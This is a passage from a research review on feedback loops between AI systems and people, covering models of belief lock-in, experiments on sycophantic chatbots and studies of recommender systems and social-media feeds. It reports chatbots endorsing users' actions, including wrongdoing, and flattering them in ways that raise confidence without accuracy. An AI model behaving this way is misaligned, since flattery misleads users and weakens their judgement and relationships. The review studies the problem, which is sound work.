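The prompts may explain part of this result. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, forbade them to call the issue complex and required a clear stance. The agents received no new evidence, and they may have had the same leanings because they all ran on the same model.

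The topics are also largely matters of opinion, so the simulation shows a loss of diversity rather than agreement on a falsehood. It does not test the threshold, because it did not measure λ1 or λ2. The paper's test for falling diversity in real chats is more relevant to monitoring.

### When the lock-in result might not hold

**Trust may depend on the size of the group.** With a million users, the gain passes 1 if both trust weights are just over 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight, so lock-in may be less likely than that low threshold implies. If an AI gives the whole group as much weight as one fully trusted person, for example, λ1 is 1/(*N*−1) and the gain equals λ2, however many users there are. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

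**Trust varies between users.** In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues extend the result to unequal trust that changes slowly. The gain is then the sum, over all users, of the AI's trust in the user multiplied by the user's trust in the AI. Suppose half of 100 users trust the AI at 0.24 and the rest at 0, for an average of 0.12. If the AI learns only from the trusting half, and its trust in each of them is also 0.24, the gain is 2.88. If it learns only from the other half, the gain is zero. Average trust is therefore of little use for estimating the gain unless researchers also know whose feedback reaches the training data.

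**Trust may be limited.** In the lock-in model, hearing from more people always adds confidence. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead has each person divide a fixed amount of trust between neighbours and an AI. Beliefs then always settle, but they can settle on the wrong answer, for example when the AI trains mainly on the views of a majority whose members already reinforce one another. A test for gains above 1 would miss this harm.

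**People may keep learning from the world.** In the lock-in model, confident people give new measurements almost no weight. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, users' surroundings keep influencing their values just as strongly, so the assistant only delays adaptation. The lag is 40 steps at the default settings and would fall to 24 if the assistant updated its picture of users five times as fast. The delay can still be long after a large sudden change: users under weak AI influence recovered quickly, but those under strong influence remained badly adapted in a 150-step run. Whether to expect permanent lock-in or a long delay depends partly on how much confident people still respond to evidence.

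**The AI may have its own sources.** Qiu and colleagues list independent AI abilities and human fact-checking among the forces that oppose lock-in, but leave open how strong they are. In their equations, a steady supply of new evidence can't prevent lock-in while the gain stays above 1, because the evidence adds the same amount of confidence at every step while the echo multiplies it. Good evidence at the start would make the final error smaller. To prevent lock-in, the evidence would have to reduce one of the trust weights, for instance by leading developers to rely less on users' opinions about matters of fact.

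Users and AI may notice the double counting, but preference training usually does not account for it. According to *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method assumes that feedback varies independently around the truth, which fails when ratings are systematically biased.

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small language models could learn to discount copied reports. Each report was labelled as a new observation or a copy of an earlier report. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, the models barely used the labels. Eight rounds of copying moved their estimates by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to move a 50% estimate to 73%.

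Huang and colleagues then trained the models to keep their estimates steady when a report was only a copy. This reduced the drift by 89–91%, and the models still responded to new evidence. The training also reduced drift in a simulated loop in which a more confident model gained more trust and simulated people then repeated its reports more often.

The method depends on the labels, which real posts and ratings often lack. Telling users about the echo may not be enough either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which repetition influenced people even when they knew the statements shared a source.

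### Choosing a link to cut

Changing a number in a system rarely changes how the system behaves. In the essay that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, Meadows observes that spending more on police has not made crime go away. One of the exceptions is a number that controls the gain of a reinforcing loop, such as a birth rate. A ranking of possible interventions can therefore start with gain and then consider what each one would involve:

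- **Effect on gain.** Estimate the gain after the largest realistic cut, and check that it stays below 1 if the other links are stronger than expected. If the gain is already below 1, compare the total harm. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total.
- **Who controls the link.** A developer can change a training weight with one decision. A cut that depends on millions of users staying sceptical needs constant effort.
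- **Delay.** Something that grows by 10% a month doubles in a little over seven months, so a remedy that takes a year may arrive too late. Late cuts also take longer to work. In the lock-in example, if the gain drops from 1.44 to 0.72 after ten passes, the echoed confidence needs about eleven more to return to its starting level.
- **Side effects.** Find out what else the link carries. Users' feedback contains flattery, but also reports of real mistakes. Check too whether the cut would weaken a balancing loop.
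- **Ease of reversal.** Prefer a change that someone can undo if the estimate proves wrong, and decide in advance what result would justify undoing it.

Slowing a loop down can help when people cannot respond faster. *Leverage Points*, a summary of Meadows's work, quotes her view that this offers more leverage than wishing delays away. The benefit depends on the loop. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in a society of two groups, an AI that updates slowly enough can improve learning across a range of conditions, but if it updates too fast, almost no choice of training weights reliably improves learning. In the model by Bos and Bosi, slower retraining only delays the outcome.

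In the lock-in example, halving either trust weight gives exactly the same gain, but the two cuts differ in other ways, so gain alone may not be enough to choose between them. The entries below are rough judgements.

| | Halve the AI's trust in users (λ1) | Halve users' trust in the AI (λ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.44 → 0.72 | 1.44 → 0.72 |
| Who controls it | Developer | Users, and the designers of the interface |
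| Delay | Until the next training run | Weeks for some users, much longer for others |
| Side effects | The AI learns less from users who are right | Users ignore more of the AI's correct answers |
| Reversal | Restore the weight in a later version | Trust may return slowly or not at all |

Based on these entries, λ1 is the better target if the developer is willing to change it. Otherwise, the remaining target is λ2, the only weight anyone else can reduce.

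## Testing for a loop between chatbots and their users

Most experiments on flattering chatbots vary how much the chatbot flatters and measure only the effect on the user. A few measure influence in both directions within a conversation, trace a bias as it passes from people to an AI system and on to other people, or follow users for weeks. The results depend heavily on what the flattering chatbot is compared with.

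### How often chatbots take the user's side

The conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues is now part of a longer article, published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers also report that 11 language models were 49% more likely than humans to endorse something the user had done or planned to do. This figure could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was "48% higher". The models therefore endorsed 58% of the actions if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points.

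The overall figure of 49 means percentage points. The article's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, and for one set of questions that baseline is 0%, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. That set consists of 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In a third set, statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed 47%. The overall figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the article gives no human baseline for the third set.

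The rates for advice questions and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. On the advice questions, the median model clearly endorsed or rejected the action in only 885 of 3,027 cases, so the 87% is not a percentage of all its answers. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

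### What one flattering conversation does

The *Science* article reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a single reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, described earlier, people discussed a real conflict of their own.

Participants who received flattering replies felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the two experiments with imagined disputes and by 25% in the one with real disputes. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Yet the participants who were flattered were 13% more inclined to use the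 chatbot again, in the experiment with real disputes and in one of the two with imagined disputes.

One of the experiments tested a possible balancing loop, in which wariness of AI would protect people from its flattery. Some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. The first group trusted the reply more, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how far flattery shifted their judgement.

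The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the comparison chatbot was not neutral. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 25% is therefore the difference between a chatbot that always sides with the user and one that always condemns them.

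On the seven-point scale, the reported difference implies average scores of about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. The whole difference could be due to criticism, if people who talked to no chatbot would have scored 5.2, or to flattery, if they would have scored 4.2. The team acknowledges the lack of a neutral group and explains that participants often read neutral replies as agreement. The experiments show that a chatbot's stance affects its users, but not that flattery leaves them worse off than no advice.

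### More confident but no closer to the truth

A user's confidence can rise for good reasons, so a test of flattery also needs a question with a right answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* uses a version of a classic psychology puzzle. Its 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were of it, and the chatbot gave them more examples.

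Many people might first guess that the numbers go up by two. A chatbot instructed to confirm that guess might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. One instructed to challenge it might offer 2-8-14, which fits only the true rule.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
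| Praised the participant, with no instruction on examples | 11.8% |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, told only to run the game | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm their guesses. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the difference between random examples and the ordinary chatbot is too large to be chance. The confidence results are slightly less reliable, because 16% of people who saw random examples left without giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

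The paper also proves that this can happen to a perfectly logical person who does not know how the chatbot chooses its examples. Suppose a user thinks two rules are equally likely: a narrow one that allows 10 sequences, and a broad one that allows 100, including those 10. The user names the narrow rule, so the chatbot picks one of the 10. That sequence had a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule but only a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. A user who believes the chatbot drew it at random from the sequences the true rule allows becomes 91% sure of the narrow rule, and 99% sure after a second example. But the chatbot would have picked from those 10 whichever rule was true.

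If the user names the broad rule instead, the chatbot picks from all 100 sequences, and nine times out of ten the example disproves the narrow rule. Half of such users will name each rule. Most of them become surer, but their average belief in the narrow rule stays at exactly 50%.

The experiment does not test the return link, because nobody measured whether a more confident user drew more agreement from the chatbot.

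### Does flattery escalate within a conversation?

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in both directions. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Meta's Llama models side by side without knowing which was which. GPT-5.4 then scored every message, including the users' own, from 1 to 10 for sycophancy. For users' messages, a high score meant excessive praise of the chatbot or agreement with it.

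The analysis of feedback covered 486 people and the two chatbot versions that had undergone preference training. Each extra point of sycophancy in the chatbot's message predicted 0.057 more points in the user's next message, and each extra point in the user's message predicted 0.151 more in the chatbot's reply. Both estimates allow for how sycophantic the side being predicted had been in its own previous message. Both are positive, so the paper describes the two sides' sycophancy as mutually reinforcing.

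The loop was nevertheless far too weak to grow. To calculate its gain, we also need to know how long an increase lasts on each side, which the paper's appendix reports. From one turn to the next, the chatbot carried over 0.39 of its excess sycophancy and the user 0.17. Suppose the chatbot becomes one point more sycophantic than usual:

1. Its excess fades by more than half each turn and adds up to about 1.64 points over the conversation.
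2. That adds 1.64 × 0.057 = 0.093 points to the user's messages, or 0.11 once the user's own carry-over is included.
3. The user's excess adds 0.11 × 0.151 = 0.017 points to the chatbot's replies.

One pass around the loop therefore returns less than 2% of the original disturbance. The growth factor per turn, which is the largest eigenvalue, is about 0.40, compared with 0.39 if users had no influence on the chatbot. Both links would have to be nearly eight times as strong for sycophancy to grow by itself.

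For relationship-seeking, in which one side treats the other as a friend, the same calculation gives a gain of about 3%. A loop can therefore be statistically clear and still have almost no effect on the course of a conversation.

The gain may not be 2% in every chatbot conversation. The numbers are associations, and a change of topic could make both sides warmer at once. Scoring errors would tend to hide real links. The conversations were short, typically about five turns, and 90% of users received the lowest possible sycophancy score, which left little variation to study.

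Because this analysis measures praise for the chatbot rather than confidence in a belief, it would also miss a user who grows more convinced of a conspiracy without praising it. An average can obscure a small number of people with a much higher gain, which matters because the documented cases of delusion are rare and involve far longer conversations.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users responded to the chatbot's sycophancy as strongly as real people did, but the link from user to chatbot reversed. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became slightly less so (−0.084, compared with +0.151 for real users). For relationship-seeking, neither link matched the human results. The simulated users were also much more flattering than real ones, with an average score of 3.4 compared with 1.2.

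This weakens the evidence from simulated conversations such as those of Dohnány and colleagues, in which one language model led another to produce paranoid replies. Such conversations can show that a loop is possible and help researchers design a test, but Kirk and colleagues found that simulations may be wrong even about whether a link is positive or negative.

### A bias passed from people to AI and on to other people

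In an earlier series of experiments with 1,401 participants, *How Human-AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (2025), Glickman and Sharot followed a bias through a longer chain. In the main experiment, people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether they were more sad or more happy on average. They chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers then became more likely to choose "sad" themselves.

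The design shows that an AI system can learn a small human bias, amplify it and pass it on, which experiments on one link cannot show. A similar chain made up only of people did not amplify the bias. People who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so the chain can also pass on improvements.

However, the experiment went through the loop only once. No further network was trained on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. The network was also an image classifier that gave one-word verdicts and was not trained to please users. The bias grew because of how the network learned from noisy answers, so the result supports a loop through training data more than one through flattery.

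### Three weeks of advice

Trust and habits take longer than an afternoon to change. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Over 12 sessions, those with a chatbot talked to it about personal dilemmas such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version's answers went through a second step that removed any approving language.

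People would usually rather take personal problems to friends and family than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), though it spent no less time with other people.

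The shift towards the chatbot appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a single step than accelerating growth. However, participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, so the increase must have come from changes in the users. Their certainty and how good they felt after a session stayed flat or fell slightly.

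The trial could not detect a loop between trust and use because the researchers fixed the number of sessions, so participants who came to rely on the assigned chatbot could not use it more during the study. A trial that let people choose how often to return would test whether trust increases use, and could record whether heavier use led to still greater trust.

A shorter experiment by the same team suggests how flattery might weaken a balancing loop. The team randomly assigned 592 people to discuss a personal problem once with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected a friend, partner or relative to take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). If they then skip talking to that person, they lose a chance to hear that they are wrong, but the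 team did not record whether they skipped it.

### Flattering advice that brought people closer together

If chatbots push people further in the direction they already favour, two people who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, latest version October 2026) tested this prediction with about 1,500 people in the United States and found the reverse.

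The experiment used 30 decisions that economists often study. In one, participants have $3 and choose how much to send to a stranger, who receives double the amount unless it gets lost on the way. Others involve investing, estimating a tax bill or supporting an economic policy. Each participant made ten decisions. They first indicated which way they were leaning, and then either decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

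The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with about 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, talking to it narrowed the gap between the two sides' average decisions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the 1.03 that separated them without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

The estimates indicated convergence in 25 of the 30 decisions, and the evidence for it was at least moderately strong in ten. Only one decision, about how much to pay for coffee, showed comparable evidence of divergence. Moral decisions did not differ significantly from the others.

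The most likely explanation is that even a biased adviser passes on useful information. In decisions with a correct answer, people who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors. People who leaned in opposite directions also moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts or raised more opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

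That assumption is the main theoretical difference from the number puzzle. The logical user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* goes wrong because they think the examples are a fair sample. If they knew that the chatbot had chosen 8-10-12 to match their guess, they would learn nothing from the example and their confidence would not rise. The strength of the link from endorsement to confidence may therefore depend on how well people estimate the chatbot's bias.

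They may estimate it better in some settings than in others. A chatbot that explains a tax schedule gives the user facts to check, but when a user tells it one side of a family quarrel, it has few facts to offer beyond those the user supplied. Participants in the conflict experiments often called the flattering chatbot fair or objective. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may reinforce people's views more in politics and in conflicts between groups.

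### Why the studies seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparison groups are set side by side.

| Study | Flattering chatbot compared with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Critical chatbot | One conversation | 25% more convinced of being right in a real conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | Three weeks | Weaker preference for friends' advice; no difference in certainty |
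| *A Rational Analysis* | Random examples | Three rounds | Fewer people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Minutes per decision | Opposite-leaning people moved closer together |

**The comparison group.** Conlon and Schwardmann's data show how much the choice of comparison group matters. With their more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user with 77% of its arguments, the gap between the two sides was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. It was 0.18 standard deviations larger than with the ordinary chatbot. From the same people's decisions, researchers would have concluded that flattery is harmless if they had made only the first comparison, or that it drives people apart if they had made only the second.

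The effects of a sycophantic chatbot are also much weaker when it is compared with a neutral chatbot than with a critical one. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that criticism accounts for much of the effect in the conflict experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but the evidence is not conclusive because the two teams asked different questions and used different conflicts.

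The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know what would happen without one, while a developer choosing between two versions needs to compare those versions. Estimating gain is like the developer's problem, because gain describes the effect of a small increase in flattery. In that comparison, extra flattery does keep people closer to their initial leanings. Chatbots can therefore improve decisions overall even though more flattery makes users' views firmer.

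The studies measured different outcomes under similar names: whether people felt they were in the right about a quarrel, how sure they were of a rule about numbers, and how much money they chose to invest. Even within one experiment, confidence can mean two things. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were more confident that they had made the best decision, but not more confident that their initial leaning had been right. Researchers who asked only "How sure are you?" would have treated the greater confidence in the decision as a warning sign.

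None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people learn to discount flattery or come to depend on it. A single conversation can change people's judgement but may not change their habits. Three weeks can change whom they want to ask without making them more certain. Frequent AI users moved further from their initial leanings in the economic decisions, which may be a sign of learning, but they may also differ from other people in many other ways.

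### Do users want more flattery?

A loop through training or competition can only form if users reward each increase in flattery. Some evidence suggests that they do. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked to choose one to continue with, 55% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to explain that it understood them best, but no more likely to think that it gave the most useful advice.

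*PRISM-X* also found that users gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers. Each extra point on the ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, after controlling for answer length and three other traits. An extra point for specificity and detail was associated with an increase more than twice as large. Users therefore reward sycophancy, but a developer can please them more by making answers specific.

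Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite when they raised flattery above the usual level. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference is only weakly significant. These effects are tiny, but the loop depends on users preferring the more sycophantic chatbot.

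These findings are consistent if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. People may prefer a warm chatbot to a neutral one and still dislike one that agrees with everything. The loop would then push flattery towards the level users like best instead of raising it without limit. That level could still be harmful. It may be higher for personal dilemmas than for tax bills, but no experiment has yet compared several levels of flattery across both kinds of question.

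*PRISM-X* nearly completes a full pass through the training loop. Two of its models had been trained on ratings that the participants and others gave two years earlier. This training had made the models more sycophantic, and the participants preferred them. But Kirk and colleagues did not train another model on the new ratings. Doing so would measure the gain by showing whether the second increase in sycophancy was larger or smaller than the first.

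Comparing older and newer models offers an indirect test, because newer models should flatter more if flattery grew with each round of training. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, however, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has changed by only −0.24 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from no change. The models had room to flatter more, since the version instructed to flatter scored higher than all of them.

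This is evidence against rapid growth across the industry. The loop may be weak, or developers may have worked against it. But the measure covers only the first reply to questions about economic decisions, so it would not detect flattery that increases only in long, personal conversations. It also counts a reply with no arguments on either side as an even split, which happened in 27% of cases and makes the models look more alike.

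## What social media and recommender systems show

Researchers have studied feedback in recommender systems for much longer than in chatbots, using simulations, audits and experiments on people. Simulations can model a whole loop over years, but with invented users. Audits record what a live system recommends, often to automated accounts, so they leave out how people react. Experiments measure people's reactions, but usually to a single change to the feed, kept in place for weeks or months. Simulations almost always produce reinforcing loops. In most experiments on real platforms, the feed changes a great deal, but political attitudes change little or not at all.

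### How a ranking comes to favour what it already shows

An item's clicks depend on how often the system shows it as well as on how much people like it. This is called exposure bias. If an item gets extra clicks by chance, a system that uses clicks to measure appeal will show it more often, collect more clicks on it, and then show it even more.

Suppose a feed has two videos, A and B. People click on A 10% of the times they see it and on B 10.5% of the times, so B is slightly better. By luck, A gets 52 of the first 100 clicks. In each later round, the feed divides its showings between the videos according to their clicks in the round before. One rule divides showings in proportion to clicks. A second rule divides them in proportion to the square of the clicks, which favours the leader more strongly, much as the top position in a real feed gets more than its share of attention. The table gives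 A's share of the clicks, ignoring any further luck.

| Round | Showings in proportion to clicks | Showings in proportion to clicks squared |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 1 | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 57.4% |
| 5 | 45.9% | 74.1% |
| 7 | 43.5% | 98.3% |

Under the first rule, the better video, B, soon overtakes the lucky one, while under the second, the lucky one takes nearly everything. If the videos were equally good, a small lead would stay the same from round to round under the first rule (a gain of 1) and double each round under the second (a gain of 2). B's small advantage in quality is therefore enough to decide the outcome only under the first rule.

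The feed could correct the error by dividing clicks by showings, which would give the click rates of 10.5% and 10%. But by round 7 the second feed shows B less than 2% of the time, so evidence in B's favour accumulates very slowly. To find its own mistakes, a system has to keep showing some items that it currently ranks low.

### What the simulations found and what they assumed

Current concern about these loops took shape in simulations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and let them choose from items ranked by a recommender. When the recommender trained only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike, then drifted back to the level that perfect recommendations would have produced. When it retrained every round on choices it had already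 influenced, their choices became more alike than they would have been under perfect recommendations, and the users enjoyed them no more. Users whose choices converged most tended to benefit less from the system.

Tastes could not change in this simulation, so all of the convergence was in behaviour. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same process for popular items, which became more dominant as the loop ran. The effects were generally stronger for users in a minority group.

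These papers showed that retraining alone can create a reinforcing loop, but not how strong the loop is on a real platform, because the programmers chose how readily the simulated users followed recommendations.

A newer simulation study, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), varies how often users follow recommendations. It starts from real purchases on Amazon and real listening records from the music site Last.fm, then simulates two years of choices under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. It tests five settings, ranging from simulated users who never take a recommendation to those who take nothing else.

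Earlier research had described a paradox in which recommendations widen what each person consumes while concentrating everyone's choices on the same popular items. The Amazon runs ended in roughly this pattern. Individual diversity changed only mildly, but under one recommender the inequality between items, where 0 means all items sell equally, rose from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when every choice came from the recommender. When that recommender's share of choices rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. In the Last.fm runs, individual diversity rose sharply as recommendations were used more, and concentration changed little.

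Within each run, however, the simulated users' consumption narrowed from month to month. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. But consumption also narrowed in the runs where nobody took a recommendation, so the recommender cannot be the whole cause. When users chose for themselves, they picked from a list that was 40% past favourites and 40% currently popular items. This creates a reinforcing loop without a recommender. Concentration across all users also rose at a slowing rate, as would be expected from saturation.

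### An experiment in which readers trained the ranking

Few experiments have put groups of real people in a feedback loop. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a small news site to do this. Each reader saw a list of ten stories about the same event, two from each of five political positions running from extreme left to extreme right. The reader clicked on one story and then said whether they would like or share it. Those reactions changed the order of the list for the next reader.

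In the model behind the site, the chance that a reader clicks on a story is proportional to two factors multiplied together: how high the story stands in the list, and how much readers with that person's politics prefer stories of that type. A click then earns the story popularity points:

points = (1 + η if the reader liked or shared it) × (1 − λ if the reader belongs to another political group)

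Here η is the reward for active engagement and λ is the degree of personalization. With both at 0, every click counts as one point and everyone sees the same list. With η at 100, a like or share makes a click worth 101 points. With λ at 1, each group of readers (left-wing, centrist and right-wing) has its own list, which takes no account of the other groups.

The first experiment measured how people respond to a list that does not adapt to them. In mid-2025, 432 people in the United States saw stories on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change in random order. Moving a story up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so readers were a little over twice as likely to click the top story as an equally attractive one at the bottom. Readers preferred stories that matched their own position. After clicking, about half of the readers at either extreme liked or shared the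 story, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

Those three habits are enough to predict a loop. Readers with extreme views give more likes, which moves the stories they prefer up the list. Less extreme readers on the same side then see those stories near the top and click on them more.

For the second experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues recruited 1,534 people and let the story rankings adapt to readers. They compared a neutral setting (η and λ both 0) with one that combined the full reward for engagement and full personalization. Each setting had three separate lists for each of the four topics, making 24 in all, and about 253 readers saw each list. The table shows the average position of each type of story, where 1 is the top.

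| Type of story | Neutral list | Left-wing readers' list | Right-wing readers' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

Left-wing and right-wing readers clicked about 20% more on extreme stories from their own side than readers of the neutral lists did, mostly in place of centrist stories. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. Extremism, measured as the average distance of the clicked stories from the centre, rose on all four topics, though the rise on climate change could be due to chance. Polarization, the gap between what the two sides clicked on, rose on every topic except gender policies.

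The neutral lists also learned from clicks, and they lifted centrist stories to an average position of 2.4, compared with 5.5 in a random order. Both settings therefore contained a reinforcing loop, and the choice of what to reward decided whether the loop favoured the centre or the extremes. Because the experiment compared these two loops without including a list with a fixed order, it cannot show how much either loop added.

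The study's statistical evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Readers of the same list influence one another, so only the lists are independent, and there were just three for each topic and setting. The results hold up when clicks are grouped into blocks of 10 to 50, but there are too few lists to test each topic with whole lists as the unit. The second experiment also changed the engagement reward and the personalization together. Only the simulations separate their effects, and in those, personalization had the larger effect on both measures.

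The study measured what people clicked on but not their attitudes. Each person saw only one list per topic, so nobody had time to become more extreme. A ranking can evidently learn from its most active users and pass their preferences on to others, but in the simulations extremism and polarization levelled off quickly, after 200 to 300 readers.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and YouTube

A filter bubble forms when an algorithm narrows what it shows a person. An echo chamber is a setting in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. It can result from algorithmic ranking or from people's own choice of company.

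Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, measured how common echo chambers were among all active adult Facebook users in the United States in 2020. For the median user, 50.4% of what they saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% came from those with opposing politics. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Most of what users saw was about neither politics nor news, which each made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

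These figures describe a feed but don't explain what produced it. D'Ignazi and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which people's own choices reduced their contact with opposing views more than the ranking did. They also cite a later study in which political segregation increased at every step, from what the algorithm selected to what users engaged with. Both findings are consistent with a feedback loop, because users' past choices help determine what the algorithm selects next, but neither study measured one.

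YouTube became the best-known suspected case of a feedback loop because its recommendations lead from one video to the next, but the evidence conflicts. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ribeiro and colleagues that found increased exposure to extreme content through chains of recommendations. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several other studies that there is little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube or in Google's search engine.

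Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. An audit that follows recommendations automatically can show that a path exists from ordinary videos to extreme ones, but not how many people take it or how many viewers of extreme videos went looking for them. Researchers who program an account to click on whatever comes next also assume that recommendations change what people watch, which is one of the links a feedback loop would need.

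### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The largest experiments on feeds took place during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta on three trials that changed what consenting users saw for three months. Each trial removed a different part of the suspected loop. Meta had no right to block the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced people's ranked Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. People spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. Affective polarization, disagreement on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

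*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports a second trial, which removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. They also knew less about current events. The trial found no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions.

The third study tested the echo chamber directly. Nyhan and colleagues lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded sources, political or not, for about half of 23,377 Facebook users. Such content fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what those users saw. Content from the other side rose by only 7 percentage points, and sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.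 The results rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them.

Users in the trial's treated group saw fewer like-minded posts, but they were more likely to react to each one they did see, especially by commenting on it or sharing it. They were less likely to engage with each post from the other side. If a feed ranked posts by engagement, these habits would lead it to show more like-minded posts again, which would work against the change.

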